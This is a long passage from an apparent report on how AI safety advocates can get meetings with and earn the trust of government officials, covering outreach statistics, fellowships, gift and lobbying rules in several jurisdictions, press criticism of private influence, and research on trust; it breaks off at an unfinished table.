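*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) recommends following up relentlessly and kindly. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, reports that nobody has been angry about the reminders and some have been grateful. This is only moderately reassuring, since García Martínez also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to say when a meeting has wasted their time. The *US Lobby Guide* from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, recommends allowing four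 to six weeks between asking for a meeting and having it, and phoning if two weeks pass without a reply.

Public posts are a poor substitute for direct messages. When CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn account, it found that most likes came from people already in the AI safety community, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers.

### Who comes to the meeting

*Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, which reports an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, shows that getting a meeting is very different from getting one with somebody senior. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives for a half-hour meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen CREDO members in each district were ready to attend, and all had given money to political campaigns. A random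 third of the offices received an email that called the attendees "active political donors", while the rest received the same email with "constituents" instead. The group sent only one reminder to offices that didn't reply.

| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone from the office | 43% | 48% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 31% | 38% |
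| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 6% | 19% |
| Chief of staff or member of Congress | 2% | 12.5% |

The donor label made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, and the small gap in the first row could easily be chance. But senior people were much more likely to attend when the group was described as donors. About 8 of 64 offices sent the member or the chief of staff to meet donors, compared with 3 of about 127 offices for constituents. These numbers are small, but a gap that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

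Kalla and Broockman can't tell why the label worked. Offices may have hoped for donations, or assumed that donors knew more about policy. If they assumed donors knew more, an AI researcher's expertise might get the same access. If they hoped for donations, it won't, and technology companies and investors will have a large advantage. Either way, an unknown researcher should expect to meet a junior staffer first. The experiment may also overstate a researcher's chances of getting any meeting, because CREDO's visitors lived in the district and most AI researchers who write to an office don't.

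The group asked for meetings in district offices, which probably made the meetings less useful. In more than a quarter of the meetings that constituents got, they met a local staffer whose role rarely involves policy. For this reason, PauseAI's guide advises people with a policy proposal to ask for the Washington office.

### What an introduction adds

In *Revolving door lobbyists*, the economists Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) estimated how much a connection to a US senator is worth to a Washington lobbyist. Lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator had been more senior or sat on more powerful committees.

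The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy and procedure just after the senator left as just before, so the drop in revenue suggests that clients had been paying for the connection itself. But the drop measures only what clients would pay for, and they may overestimate what a connection can do. The lobbyists also kept about three quarters of their revenue, so most of what they sold didn't depend on one senator. An outsider who knows only one minister's adviser, however well, is in a more fragile position than those lobbyists were.

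Few AI researchers have worked for a senator, but others can gain a little of the same advantage by asking for introductions. García Martínez tries to end every meeting by asking whether a colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if that person is hard to reach. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that the campaign had no contacts in parliament at first, and that meetings became easier to arrange once 40 or 50 members supported it, partly because supporters introduced colleagues. More constituents were also writing to their members by then, so introductions don't fully explain the change.

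An introduction takes almost no effort from the outsider, but it can hurt the introducer's reputation if the meeting goes badly. Introductions also tend to lead to similar people, much as information in Zelizer's study spread between officemates from the same party. A chain of introductions that begins with one worried backbencher could easily pass through ten more and never reach the finance ministry.

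### Placing people inside government

A fellowship removes the need for a first meeting by placing a technical expert in the office. The Horizon Fellowship trains people in AI, biotechnology and other fields, and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. The call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 congressional fellows (27%) became full-time congressional staffers, one of them as an adviser on AI and other subjects to Senator Cynthia Lummis. These rates are weak evidence of which programme is better, because Horizon counts a much wider range of jobs.

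The European programme Talos says 58 of its 83 alumni since 2022 have moved into work that contributes directly to AI safety. Some joined the European Commission or the UK's AI safety institute, but the 58 also include people who went to think tanks. All these programmes choose applicants who already want such careers, so many might have found similar jobs without a fellowship.

A fellow sees drafts early and can answer a colleague's question the same afternoon, which no visitor can do. But although Horizon pays the salary, the host organisation directs all the work, so a fellow doesn't represent the AI safety community in the office. A fellow who quietly passed drafts to former colleagues would betray the host's trust and probably make it harder to place the next fellow. Journalists have also criticised these networks as a private route to influence.

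The cost also differs. A mid-level Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, excluding training, and works in one office. ControlAI met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months with roughly one person's working time. The fellowship makes more sense for reaching a very important office that seldom sees outsiders, such as a security agency, while cold emails are better when nobody yet knows which of several hundred offices will be interested. Introductions are worth asking for in both cases.

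### Approaching civil servants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from elected politicians and their staff. Civil servants don't have to win elections, so they have no special reason to give constituents or donors their time. They may need a manager's permission to meet an outsider, and may have to record the meeting. They may have to refuse a meeting just before an election, or while their department is choosing a supplier in the outsider's field.

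It helps to write an invitation that the civil servant can forward to a manager without embarrassment. The outsider should explain who they are, who pays them, what they want to discuss and whether they want anything from the department. Half an hour in the office is an easier first request than lunch, because nobody has to work out who is allowed to pay. Offering to include a colleague makes the meeting a little less private but may get it approved.

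A consultation is a natural reason to write. Wasil's email to congressional staffers mentioned one, and mentioning a consultation should work at least as well with the civil servants who ran it, since they have to read the responses. An introduction from an official in another department probably helps more than one from a politician, which could make a neutral civil servant wary.

### From 60 names to one or two contacts

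As an illustration, suppose an outsider writes to one person in each of 60 congressional offices and sends one reminder. Suppose also that the rates Kalla and Broockman found for constituents apply, and that Wasil's four promising staffers came from 60 meetings.

| Stage | Rate | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Offices approached | | 60 |
| Somebody agrees to meet | 43% of offices, from Kalla and Broockman | 26 |
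| That person is a legislative assistant, district director or above | 31% of offices, from the same experiment | 18 |
| The person cares a lot and can help | 1 in 15 meetings, from Wasil | 1 |

Counting all 26 meetings in the last step would raise the estimate from one promising person to nearly two. But if each of the 18 has a one in 15 chance of being promising, the outsider has a 29% chance of finding nobody. The rate is also very uncertain, because four out of 60 is compatible with a true figure between about 2% and 16%. To expect four such contacts, the number Wasil found, the outsider would need a list of nearly 200 offices.

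Introductions could improve on this. If half of the 18 each introduced one colleague who agreed to meet, the outsider would get nine more meetings for very little work. Nobody has published a rate for this step, so half is a guess.

The example also shows why the outsider has to be selective after the first round. Meeting all 26 people for lunch every month would mean more than one lunch every working day. The outsider can easily have a monthly lunch with two of them and still have time to send the other 24 a short note when something relevant happens.

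### Common mistakes

It is better to choose people by what they will write, sign or block in the next six months than by their titles, even though titles are easier to look up, and to leave out anyone for whom no such action can be identified. An outsider who writes only to ministers and chiefs of staff will mostly get no reply, and a ten-minute courtesy meeting with a minister may achieve less than an hour with the person drafting the minister's options.

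The restaurant experiment in California suggests that people who already agree are easier to move. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI and found this helpful but slow, while cold outreach to the rest worked better than expected. Party was a poor guide to how a meeting would go. A background in computer science, past work on environmental problems or a child with a job in technology seemed to matter more. An outsider can rarely know such things in advance, so a good part of any list should be people chosen only for their role in the decision.

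Several groups may also approach the same official without knowing about each other. If four organisations each ask a French cabinet adviser for a monthly lunch, that is a lunch about AI risk nearly every week, perhaps with four different requests. It can also happen that nobody contacts an official because each group assumes another already has.

A shared record of who met whom, when and about what would help with both problems, as long as nobody can use it to keep others out. Wasil found the existing community too protective towards newcomers, and warns that badly run coordination can leave people waiting for a consensus that never comes. The record should also leave out anything that the officials named in it would mind reading, since they may see it one day.

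## Rules on meals and lobbying, and the objection to private influence

An official who agrees to lunch may not be allowed to let the outsider pay. The simplest solution is for each to pay for their own food. This probably won't reduce the outsider's influence much, since none of the explanations offered for the California restaurant result depends on who paid. An outsider should still know the rules, because an offer to pay can embarrass an official who has to decline, and because some lunches go on a public record no matter who pays.

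### Paying for lunch in Washington

As of August 2026, eCFR's *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts* allows employees of US federal agencies to accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source. If a meal costs more than $20, the official has to pay for all of it, not just the excess. People from the same organisation count as one source, so if two researchers from one group each buy an official a $20 lunch, the group can spend only $10 more on that official until January.

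An AI safety group can hardly avoid these limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Receipt of Gifts by Federal Employees in the Executive Branch* explains that they apply to gifts from anyone who seeks official action from the official's agency, and to gifts given because of the official's position. A group that wants an agency to test AI models probably meets both conditions.

Gifts between real friends are exempt, but a regular lunch companion may not count as a friend. In one example in the regulation, an employee of the Federal Trade Commission has become friendly with three law firm partners through work. The employee can't accept a place in a golf tournament from them, because the firm is paying and the motive is business. A researcher who has spent a year buying lunches for an official on an employer's expense account is in much the same position as the partners.

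In Congress the limits are higher but depend on who pays. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), members and staffers may accept a meal worth less than $50, as long as the total from one source stays below $100 a year. The Senate's limits are almost identical, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Gifts*. In both chambers, the exception doesn't cover meals from registered lobbyists or from organisations that employ or retain one. If a safety group hires a registered lobbyist, its researchers can't use the exception to buy a staffer a $15 sandwich with the group's money. US law generally requires registration when someone makes more than one lobbying contact for an employer or client and, over three months, spends at least a fifth of their time working for that employer or client on lobbying.

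Buying a staffer coffee is easier because gifts worth less than $10 generally don't count towards the yearly limit in either chamber, although the Senate Ethics Committee warns that repeated small gifts from one source may violate the spirit of the rule. Senate staffers may also accept dinner at the home of someone who isn't a registered lobbyist, as long as the host pays personally. This exception doesn't cover restaurant meals.

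Roundtables can run into the same problem. The Senate's exception for widely attended events requires at least 25 expected guests from outside Congress, which rules out most roundtables. Organisers can instead serve light refreshments that don't amount to a meal.

Buying lunch for a member or staffer is a particularly bad idea when the outsider wants something specific. The House Ethics Committee (2025) reminds members and staffers that they may never ask for a gift or accept one linked to an official action. Asking for an amendment over lunch is normal lobbying, but an outsider who also pays for the lunch invites suspicion that the meal is connected to the request.

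There is little public record of this. House staffers don't have to keep formal records of meals they accept under the $50 exception. Registered lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the chamber or agency they contacted but not the person they spoke to.

### Who keeps a record in London, Brussels and Paris

The UK's Civil Service Code sets a test instead of a price limit. Civil servants must not accept hospitality that "might reasonably be seen to compromise their personal judgement or integrity", as quoted in the UK Government's guide *Civil Servants Receiving Hospitality* (about 2009). Departments add their own rules.

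The guide tells staff to record all hospitality from outside government except minor refreshments and sandwich lunches. This includes a meal with a friend if the purpose was business or the friend's employer paid. The guide also warns that frequent hospitality from one organisation could make it look as if that organisation were influencing the department. An outsider who pays for a monthly lunch would be providing almost exactly this kind of hospitality.

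Most of these records stay inside the department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials' business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024), departments publish hospitality records only for directors and more senior officials, and meeting records only for a smaller group, mainly permanent secretaries (the top civil servants in each department) and directors general. The person who drafts a policy is usually too junior for either list. For special advisers, departments publish hospitality records but not ordinary meetings with outsiders.

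The lists come out quarterly, up to six months after the event. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, recommended monthly publication, but the government kept the quarterly schedule, according to Spotlight on Corruption (2024), an anti-corruption charity.

The UK's register of consultant lobbyists does little to fill the gap, because the 2014 law that created it covers only people who lobby ministers or permanent secretaries for paying clients. Someone who speaks only for their own employer doesn't have to register, so most AI safety researchers wouldn't appear on it.

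The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that try to influence EU policy, along with their aims and funding. Under decisions the European Commission adopted in December 2024, commissioners, their cabinets and Commission managers may discuss policy only with registered organisations, and must publish details of those meetings, including minutes. A planned lunch about policy counts as a meeting, but chance or purely private encounters don't. Officials below management level don't have to publish their meetings.

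In France, a 2016 law known as Sapin II set up a lobbying register under the public ethics authority, the HATVP. An organisation generally has to register if somebody there spends most of their time trying to influence public decisions, or if it approaches officials for that purpose at least ten times in a year. A monthly lunch with one ministerial adviser could be enough. The yearly declarations give the subject and the type of official, but not the official's name. Meetings that the official requested don't count. The French and EU rules have changed, so an outsider should check the current text.

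### The same lunch with different officials

Suppose a researcher from an AI safety non-profit offers to buy a restaurant lunch for officials in Washington, London and Brussels to discuss how governments should test AI models. Each official's meal would be worth about $24.

| Guest | Can the researcher pay? | What the public routinely learns |
|---|---|---|
| US agency employee | No. The official has to pay the full $24. If the meal cost $19, the researcher could pay twice a year. | Nothing |
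| UK civil servant who drafts policy | Perhaps, if the department's rules allow it | Nothing, since the entry stays in an internal register |
| UK director | Perhaps, on the same test | The official's name, the date, the non-profit's name and the word "Lunch" |
| UK permanent secretary | Perhaps, on the same test | The lunch, and a separate entry for the meeting |
| Commission official below management level | Only with permission, which staff rules require for gifts and favours from outside | Nothing |
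| Commission manager | Only with permission | The meeting and its minutes. If the non-profit hasn't registered, the manager should decline. |

Splitting the bill solves the gift problem in every row, but it can leave less of a public record than letting the researcher pay. A UK director who splits the bill has received no hospitality, and departments don't publish most directors' meetings, so the public has no record of the lunch. Someone who wants the contact to be open therefore has to do more than follow the rules.

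### Unequal access

Private contact with officials can be legal and still be unfair to people who don't have it. A monthly lunch requires someone whose employer can afford to pay for their time. In its guidance, the US Department of the Interior recognises this problem and tells staff to consider whether a gift would give the donor disproportionate access.

Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) shows who got private meetings at the UK's business department between February 2023 and June 2024. Ministers saw even large companies mostly in groups. HSBC attended 35 ministerial meetings, 31 of them group meetings. Senior officials met separately with their most frequent visitors, including Nissan, Airbus, KPMG and the Scotch Whisky Association. Airbus had ten meetings with senior officials, all without other organisations present.

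An AI safety group that copies Airbus may be correcting an imbalance with industry, but it also gains an advantage over groups with less money, such as a small charity that works on biased algorithms in welfare offices. The charity can't answer an argument it never hears, and the official may not know that anyone would dispute it.

### What Politico reported about the fellows

The best-known press criticism concerns staff placed inside government. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid for the fellows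 through Horizon, the fellowship programme described earlier, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that licensing would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had financial ties to Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

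In response to the criticism, Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Bordelon that the programme didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions. Other organisations also paid for congressional fellows, which a 1970 law allowed.

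Some of these replies are stronger than others. The article doesn't identify a clause that a fellow wrote against a senator's wishes, so it shows access but not control. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity there, so the document doesn't prove that Horizon screened anyone, but it makes the funder's interest in the programme hard to deny.

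One episode in the article is much closer to a private lunch. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, wrote a licensing proposal, shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and then emailed it to several people at another funder's policy network, asking them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final, which is an ordinary reason not to publish it, but the request looked bad in a newspaper. Anyone who sends officials confidential papers runs the same risk.

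### Whether exposure discredits the cause

Other outlets soon made the story sound worse. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's AI newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That is partly unfair, since Horizon's website listed the fellows and where they worked. Politico's later story, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted more than half a dozen sceptical researchers who thought the network was distorting how policymakers discussed AI safety.

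The complaint has since taken other forms. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to support for controls on chip exports to China. Horizon replied, much as it had to Politico, that it took no policy positions. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) raised a similar complaint about the backers of groups that publicly warn about AI.

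That same month, senior Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism itself, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the AI safety community's money and staff. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". But they also cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they think public hostility to AI has grown since the attacks began.

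The public cause seems to have survived the bad press, although nobody knows how it would have done without it. Private relationships may be more fragile. A voter can worry about AI without knowing who funds whom, but an official in that administration may now have to explain a regular lunch with someone whose salary comes from an effective altruist donor. Exposure may harm the official more than the outsider.

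Closed meetings don't always get hostile coverage. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge in March 2026, describes how the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the organisers' agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), gives 26 to 28 January. The guests included church leaders, trade unionists, conservatives and progressives, and didn't know beforehand who else was coming. The attendee list is still private.

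The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that corporations tend to take over such events because of their size and money. Nguyen's article is broadly sympathetic, though a company could complain that its critics wrote principles for it behind closed doors. Nguyen may have been sympathetic because the group published its conclusions with signatures and because the guests came from civil society rather than government. A secret meeting of 90 officials would probably have drawn more criticism.

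### How well the defences hold up

Defenders of private contact can fairly point out that industry does far more of it, as the meeting counts from London and Brussels suggest. If safety researchers stopped having lunch with officials, companies would carry on. But this defence applies only to a group that counterbalances industry, and the critics in Politico's reporting doubted this because of Open Philanthropy's ties to two leading AI companies. It also doesn't help the small charity, which now has two better-funded competitors for the official's time.

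Another defence is that officials speak frankly only in private. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep their remarks confidential, but not to hide that the meeting took place, who paid for the researcher's time or what the researcher asked for. Published minutes, as in the Commission, do risk making officials less frank, since an official who has to publish a summary may avoid admitting that a policy isn't working.

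The Horizon case suggests that disclosure answers less of the concern than some would argue. Fellows were listed on a website, yet the word "covertly" was still used. The disclosure was also incomplete. Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's current funding came from it. Fuller answers might have satisfied David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, who wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. But they wouldn't have helped anyone else get a meeting, and they wouldn't have satisfied Stretton, who objected to the arrangement itself.

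### Practical safeguards

At the start of the first meeting, an outsider should repeat what they wrote in the invitation about who pays them and what they want. Two sentences are enough: "I work for a non-profit that gets most of its money from one foundation. We want governments to test advanced AI models before companies release them." They should also disclose then any personal tie to an AI company, such as shares, a former job or a spouse who works there.

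The outsider can also ask what the official has to record and offer those details in writing. If it is unclear whether a lobbying register applies to the group, registering is usually better, although in Washington the group would then lose the $50 meal exception.

Papers for officials should be fit for publication. A draft can stay private if its author sets a date by which to publish or withdraw it. A group can also publish a quarterly list of the offices it met and the subjects it raised, without reporting what anyone said. It should tell officials about the list before the first meeting, because some will decline to meet on those terms.

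None of this makes access fairer. An outsider can help a little by offering to introduce the official to a well-informed person who disagrees, ideally from a group that rarely gets meetings. An official who has heard the best objection from someone who holds it is also less likely to drop the outsider's idea when a colleague raises the same objection.

People who are open about their funding will lose some meetings. In the current US administration, a funder's name may be enough to end a conversation. But an official who would have refused a lunch if told who was paying has good reason to be angry if they later find out from a reporter.

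## How an official comes to trust an outsider

An official takes a risk by telling a researcher over lunch that only two people check whether companies obey a new rule. The researcher could repeat it to a journalist or to somebody in the minister's office. The official also takes a risk by believing the researcher. Officials usually can't check a researcher's claim that an AI model deceived its testers, but an official who puts it in a minister's briefing will have to answer for it if it is wrong.

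Most researchers now use "trust" to mean the willingness to take such risks. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. *Understanding the psychological nature and mechanisms of political trust* (Hamm, Smidt and Mayer, 2019) calls this model the dominant approach, though Mayer co-wrote both papers.

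The definition excludes some things that look like trust. An official who attends a quarterly meeting with published minutes is cooperating but has little to lose. An official may predict exactly what a campaign group will ask for and still not want to show the group a draft.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In the model, trust depends partly on how readily the official trusts people in general. It also depends on how the official judges the outsider's ability, benevolence and integrity.

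Ability means skill in a particular area. A civil servant may rely completely on a researcher's account of how a model behaved in a test but ignore the same researcher's views on how to get a proposal past the finance ministry.

Benevolence means wanting to help the official for reasons other than personal gain. The official might see it in an outsider who spends an evening checking a table for a report that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

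Integrity means keeping to principles that the official finds acceptable, so having firm principles isn't enough. Someone who believes the public should know everything a government does might leak a draft on principle, and a civil servant wouldn't consider that integrity.

Mayer and colleagues proposed, for others to test, that integrity matters most at the start, because an official can learn about it from other people before any direct dealings. They expected benevolence to matter more later, since it takes repeated contact to see how somebody treats you. If they are right, a first lunch depends heavily on what the official's colleagues have already said about the guest, and only later lunches can show the official how benevolent the guest is.

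In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) pooled 132 samples, mostly of people at work. Trust correlated at 0.67 with perceived ability, 0.63 with benevolence and 0.62 with integrity, but only 0.27 with a person's general readiness to trust. Each of the four still predicted trust with the other three held constant.

These correlations are high, but many of the studies asked the same people about everything on a single occasion. An employee who already trusts the boss may rate the boss as able, kind and honest for that reason. The ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.68, about as strongly as they did with trust, so some employees may have been reporting a good general impression. Trust correlated less strongly, at 0.42, with taking actual risks, so an official could sincerely say that they trust a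 researcher and still not send the draft.

### Respect and attachment

McAllister's *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (1995) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Cognition-based trust is the belief that somebody is competent and reliable. A civil servant who has it expects a note promised for Thursday to arrive on Thursday, with accurate figures. Affect-based trust comes from mutual care and concern. A civil servant who has it might admit to thinking that the director's plan won't work.

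McAllister surveyed 194 managers and professionals about a colleague. Those who dealt with the colleague more often trusted them more, but the correlation was 0.39 for affect-based trust and only 0.19 for cognition-based trust. This seems to favour frequent lunches as a way to form an attachment, though people also seek out colleagues they like, and most of these pairs met far more often than an official and an outsider would. The contact scale ran from once or twice in six months to many times a day, and the average was above the middle, while a monthly lunch would be close to the bottom.

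Outsiders who feel sure that they come across as reliable may be wrong. In the same survey, the colleagues' ratings of how dependably they did their own jobs had almost no relation to how much cognition-based trust the managers had in them (a correlation of 0.06). The colleagues gave themselves an average of 6.2 out of 7, though, so there was little variation in their ratings to correlate with the managers' trust.

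McAllister argued that respect usually has to come first. When somebody with no track record does you a favour, you may suspect that they are trying to win you over. Civil servants seem especially likely to suspect this, since they have rules about gifts and some practice in spotting people who want something. An outsider might therefore do better to start by sending one correct answer on time than by making generous offers of help. McAllister's survey couldn't confirm that respect comes first, because it didn't follow the relationships over time.

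Drawing on earlier work on close relationships, McAllister suggested that people who have become attached to someone stop questioning that person's motives and explain away evidence against them. This would help an outsider who makes a mistake, but it would harm the government if the official stopped checking the outsider's claims. That is one reason to be uneasy about a strategy of befriending the people who write policy.

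McAllister's distinction between cognition-based and affect-based trust has not held up very well. *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) covers 184 studies, most of which used McAllister's questionnaire or a version of it. After correcting for measurement error, the review found that the two forms had a correlation of 0.77 for trust in leaders and 0.69 for trust in teammates. Experts who classified the questions for the review rated the affect-based ones as being about feelings only about 43% of the time.

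Legood and colleagues think the questionnaire mostly records two sets of beliefs, one about the person and one about the relationship. A civil servant might think "she knows what she's talking about" and "she wouldn't land me in trouble". An outsider who wants to understand a department's limits hopes officials will share what they know, and both sets of beliefs are associated with such sharing. Across 11 samples of co-workers and teams, knowledge sharing had a correlation of 0.36 with cognition-based trust and 0.43 with affect-based trust. The margins of error overlap, so there is little reason to plan a relationship around one form of trust and neglect the other.

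### How policymakers say they choose experts

Officials can ignore an outsider more easily than a colleague they have to work with, so it helps to know how they decide whom to listen to. For *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) interviewed 26 people who worked on health policy in two Australian states. Eighteen were civil servants, and the other eight were current or former ministers and their advisers, whom Haynes and colleagues call politicians for short.

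Most of the officials began judging a researcher before they met. More than four fifths of the civil servants said they found new experts mainly through their networks, especially through other policymakers. Three quarters of the politicians relied on a researcher's media profile, which one said was worth more than ten pages of publications. An adviser said they wouldn't know how to handle a call from an academic they had never heard of, because they would have no idea whether to trust the advice.

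Civil servants were more open to cold approaches than ministers and advisers were. They also influenced how ministers saw researchers, because they often wrote the background briefing before a meeting. One civil servant found it extremely frustrating when researchers went straight to the minister, because the department then had to guess what the researchers wanted. An outsider who bypasses the department may therefore annoy the civil servant who writes the minister's briefing about them.

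These officials took ability to mean more than knowing the science. All eight politicians and two thirds of the civil servants preferred researchers who understood how government works. One civil servant, feeling out of their depth, asked a researcher how to evaluate a programme and received a framework too impractical to use. Many AI researchers could make the same mistake if a ministry asked how two staff could test a model without access to the company's computers.

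Everyone agreed that integrity requires advice to match the research, but they disagreed about motives. Six of the eight politicians thought it very important that a researcher was sincere and not after attention or funding, but only a quarter of the civil servants shared this concern. One civil servant didn't mind if a researcher was seeking attention, as long as what they said was right. The sample is so small that this is only a hint, but political advisers may care more than civil servants about who funds an AI safety group.

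These policymakers' expectations of benevolence are more awkward to meet. They valued independence, but once they had settled on a policy they seldom worked with researchers who were not "on our side". They kept confidential discussions closed to people who might attack the government at a press conference. Half of the politicians and a third of the civil servants spoke badly of combative researchers, especially those who made "wild claims or wild predictions". This is a problem for an outsider who believes that AI could kill everyone, because officials may hear that belief as a wild prediction.

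Haynes and colleagues warn that experts may be tempted to mute their criticism to stay welcome. Alfour has a similar worry about AI safety insiders. An outsider who holds back criticism can therefore gain an official's trust while becoming less useful, possibly without either of them noticing.

Officials don't need to trust everybody they work with. Nearly a quarter of the civil servants had worked with researchers they considered poor collaborators, and would do so again if they thought it would get results. Trust from one official also has limited influence. When the interviewers asked whether a single researcher could use such relationships to change a department's decision, one civil servant said this might work for something small, but that a large policy has "so many gates along the way" at which somebody can screen the idea out.

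The interviews fit the model of ability, benevolence and integrity, but they don't test it, because Haynes and colleagues used those headings to interpret the answers. A larger problem is that they found the policymakers by asking influential researchers to name officials involved in cases where research had been used. They therefore learned much more about officials who already deal with researchers than about those the AI safety community has never reached.

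Officials may already have someone else to ask. In *Significant effects*, a health psychologist recalls that policymakers are less inclined to listen when they already have trusted sources, even if those sources lack the right expertise. DSIT ministers met industry about AI far more often than they met anyone else, so for some officials the trusted source on AI safety may well be a friendly person at an AI company. A newcomer then has to be more useful than that person on some question, which is harder than being friendly.

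### What the reviews of research use count

Large reviews seem to support the case for personal contact. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver et al., 2014) covered 145 studies of what helps or hinders policymakers in using research. More than two thirds of the studies reported contact, collaboration or relationships as a factor, and good relationships and collaboration were the most frequently mentioned help.

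An earlier review by Innvær and colleagues (2002), summarised in Bedregal's *Personal contact with researchers may increase policy-makers' use of evidence in decision-making* (2003), came to a similar conclusion about health policy. It covered 24 studies with 2,041 interviews. In 54% of the studies, people said that personal contact with researchers helped, and in 46% they said that its absence was a barrier. A third of the studies reported mistrust as a barrier. But people said just as often that timely and relevant research helped, and an official who likes a researcher may still have no use for a paper that arrives after the minister has decided.

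These percentages show how many studies mention a factor, but not how much difference it makes. If every official in every study said that a friendly researcher helped a little, friendliness would score 100%. Oliver and colleagues say that they counted mentions without weighting them.

Most of the studies also rely on people's perceptions, which 109 of the 145 reported, while 14 used documentary proof of how policymakers used evidence and 11 used observation. Nearly all the reports had academic authors, and policymakers co-wrote only three. According to *New directions in evidence-based policy research*, the studies in the 2002 review all measured perceived or hypothetical use of evidence, although 21 of the 24 looked at real decisions. The two reviews also aren't fully independent, since the second was meant to update the first and Innvær worked on both.

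People may be wrong about what influences them. Officials remember a researcher who came to see them more easily than a report a colleague summarised in an email. Researchers may prefer to think that a policymaker ignored their work because they had never met, rather than because the work was unhelpful. Oliver and colleagues found similar barriers in very different countries and policy areas, and suggest that this may be because the studies used similar methods.

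The newest review adds little on this point. Suazo-Galdames, Saracostti and Chaple-Gil (2025), in *Scientific evidence and public policy*, put 14 of the 119 articles they included in a group on trust, networks and jointly produced knowledge. They didn't assess the studies' risk of bias. They also report assessing 171 full texts and excluding 76, which would leave 95 articles rather than 119.

The reviews suggest that officials and researchers probably value personal contact, but they don't show how a policy would have differed without it. The experiments in American legislatures are better evidence of that effect. One finding was that legislators responded more to a caucus staffer than to an outside advocate, although none of the experiments measured trust.

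### How many hours a friendship takes

An outsider may want not only a good reputation but also a friendship with the official. Jeffrey Hall, who studies communication at the University of Kansas, estimates that people need about 50 hours together to go from acquaintances to casual friends, about 90 hours to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends (University of Kansas, *How to make friends?*, 2018).

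mindbodygreen's *This Is Exactly How Many Hours It Takes To Create A Lasting Friendship* reports that Hall first surveyed 355 adults who had moved within the previous six months. A second study followed people over nine weeks. Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship* reports that those who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in that time, and that people who joked, shared things about themselves and caught up with each other became closer.

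A 75-minute lunch every month adds up to 15 hours a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach Hall's thresholds at that rate and at two faster ones, assuming no one cancels.

| Hours together | Monthly lunch (15 hours a year) | Fortnightly lunch (32.5 hours) | Weekly lunch (65 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
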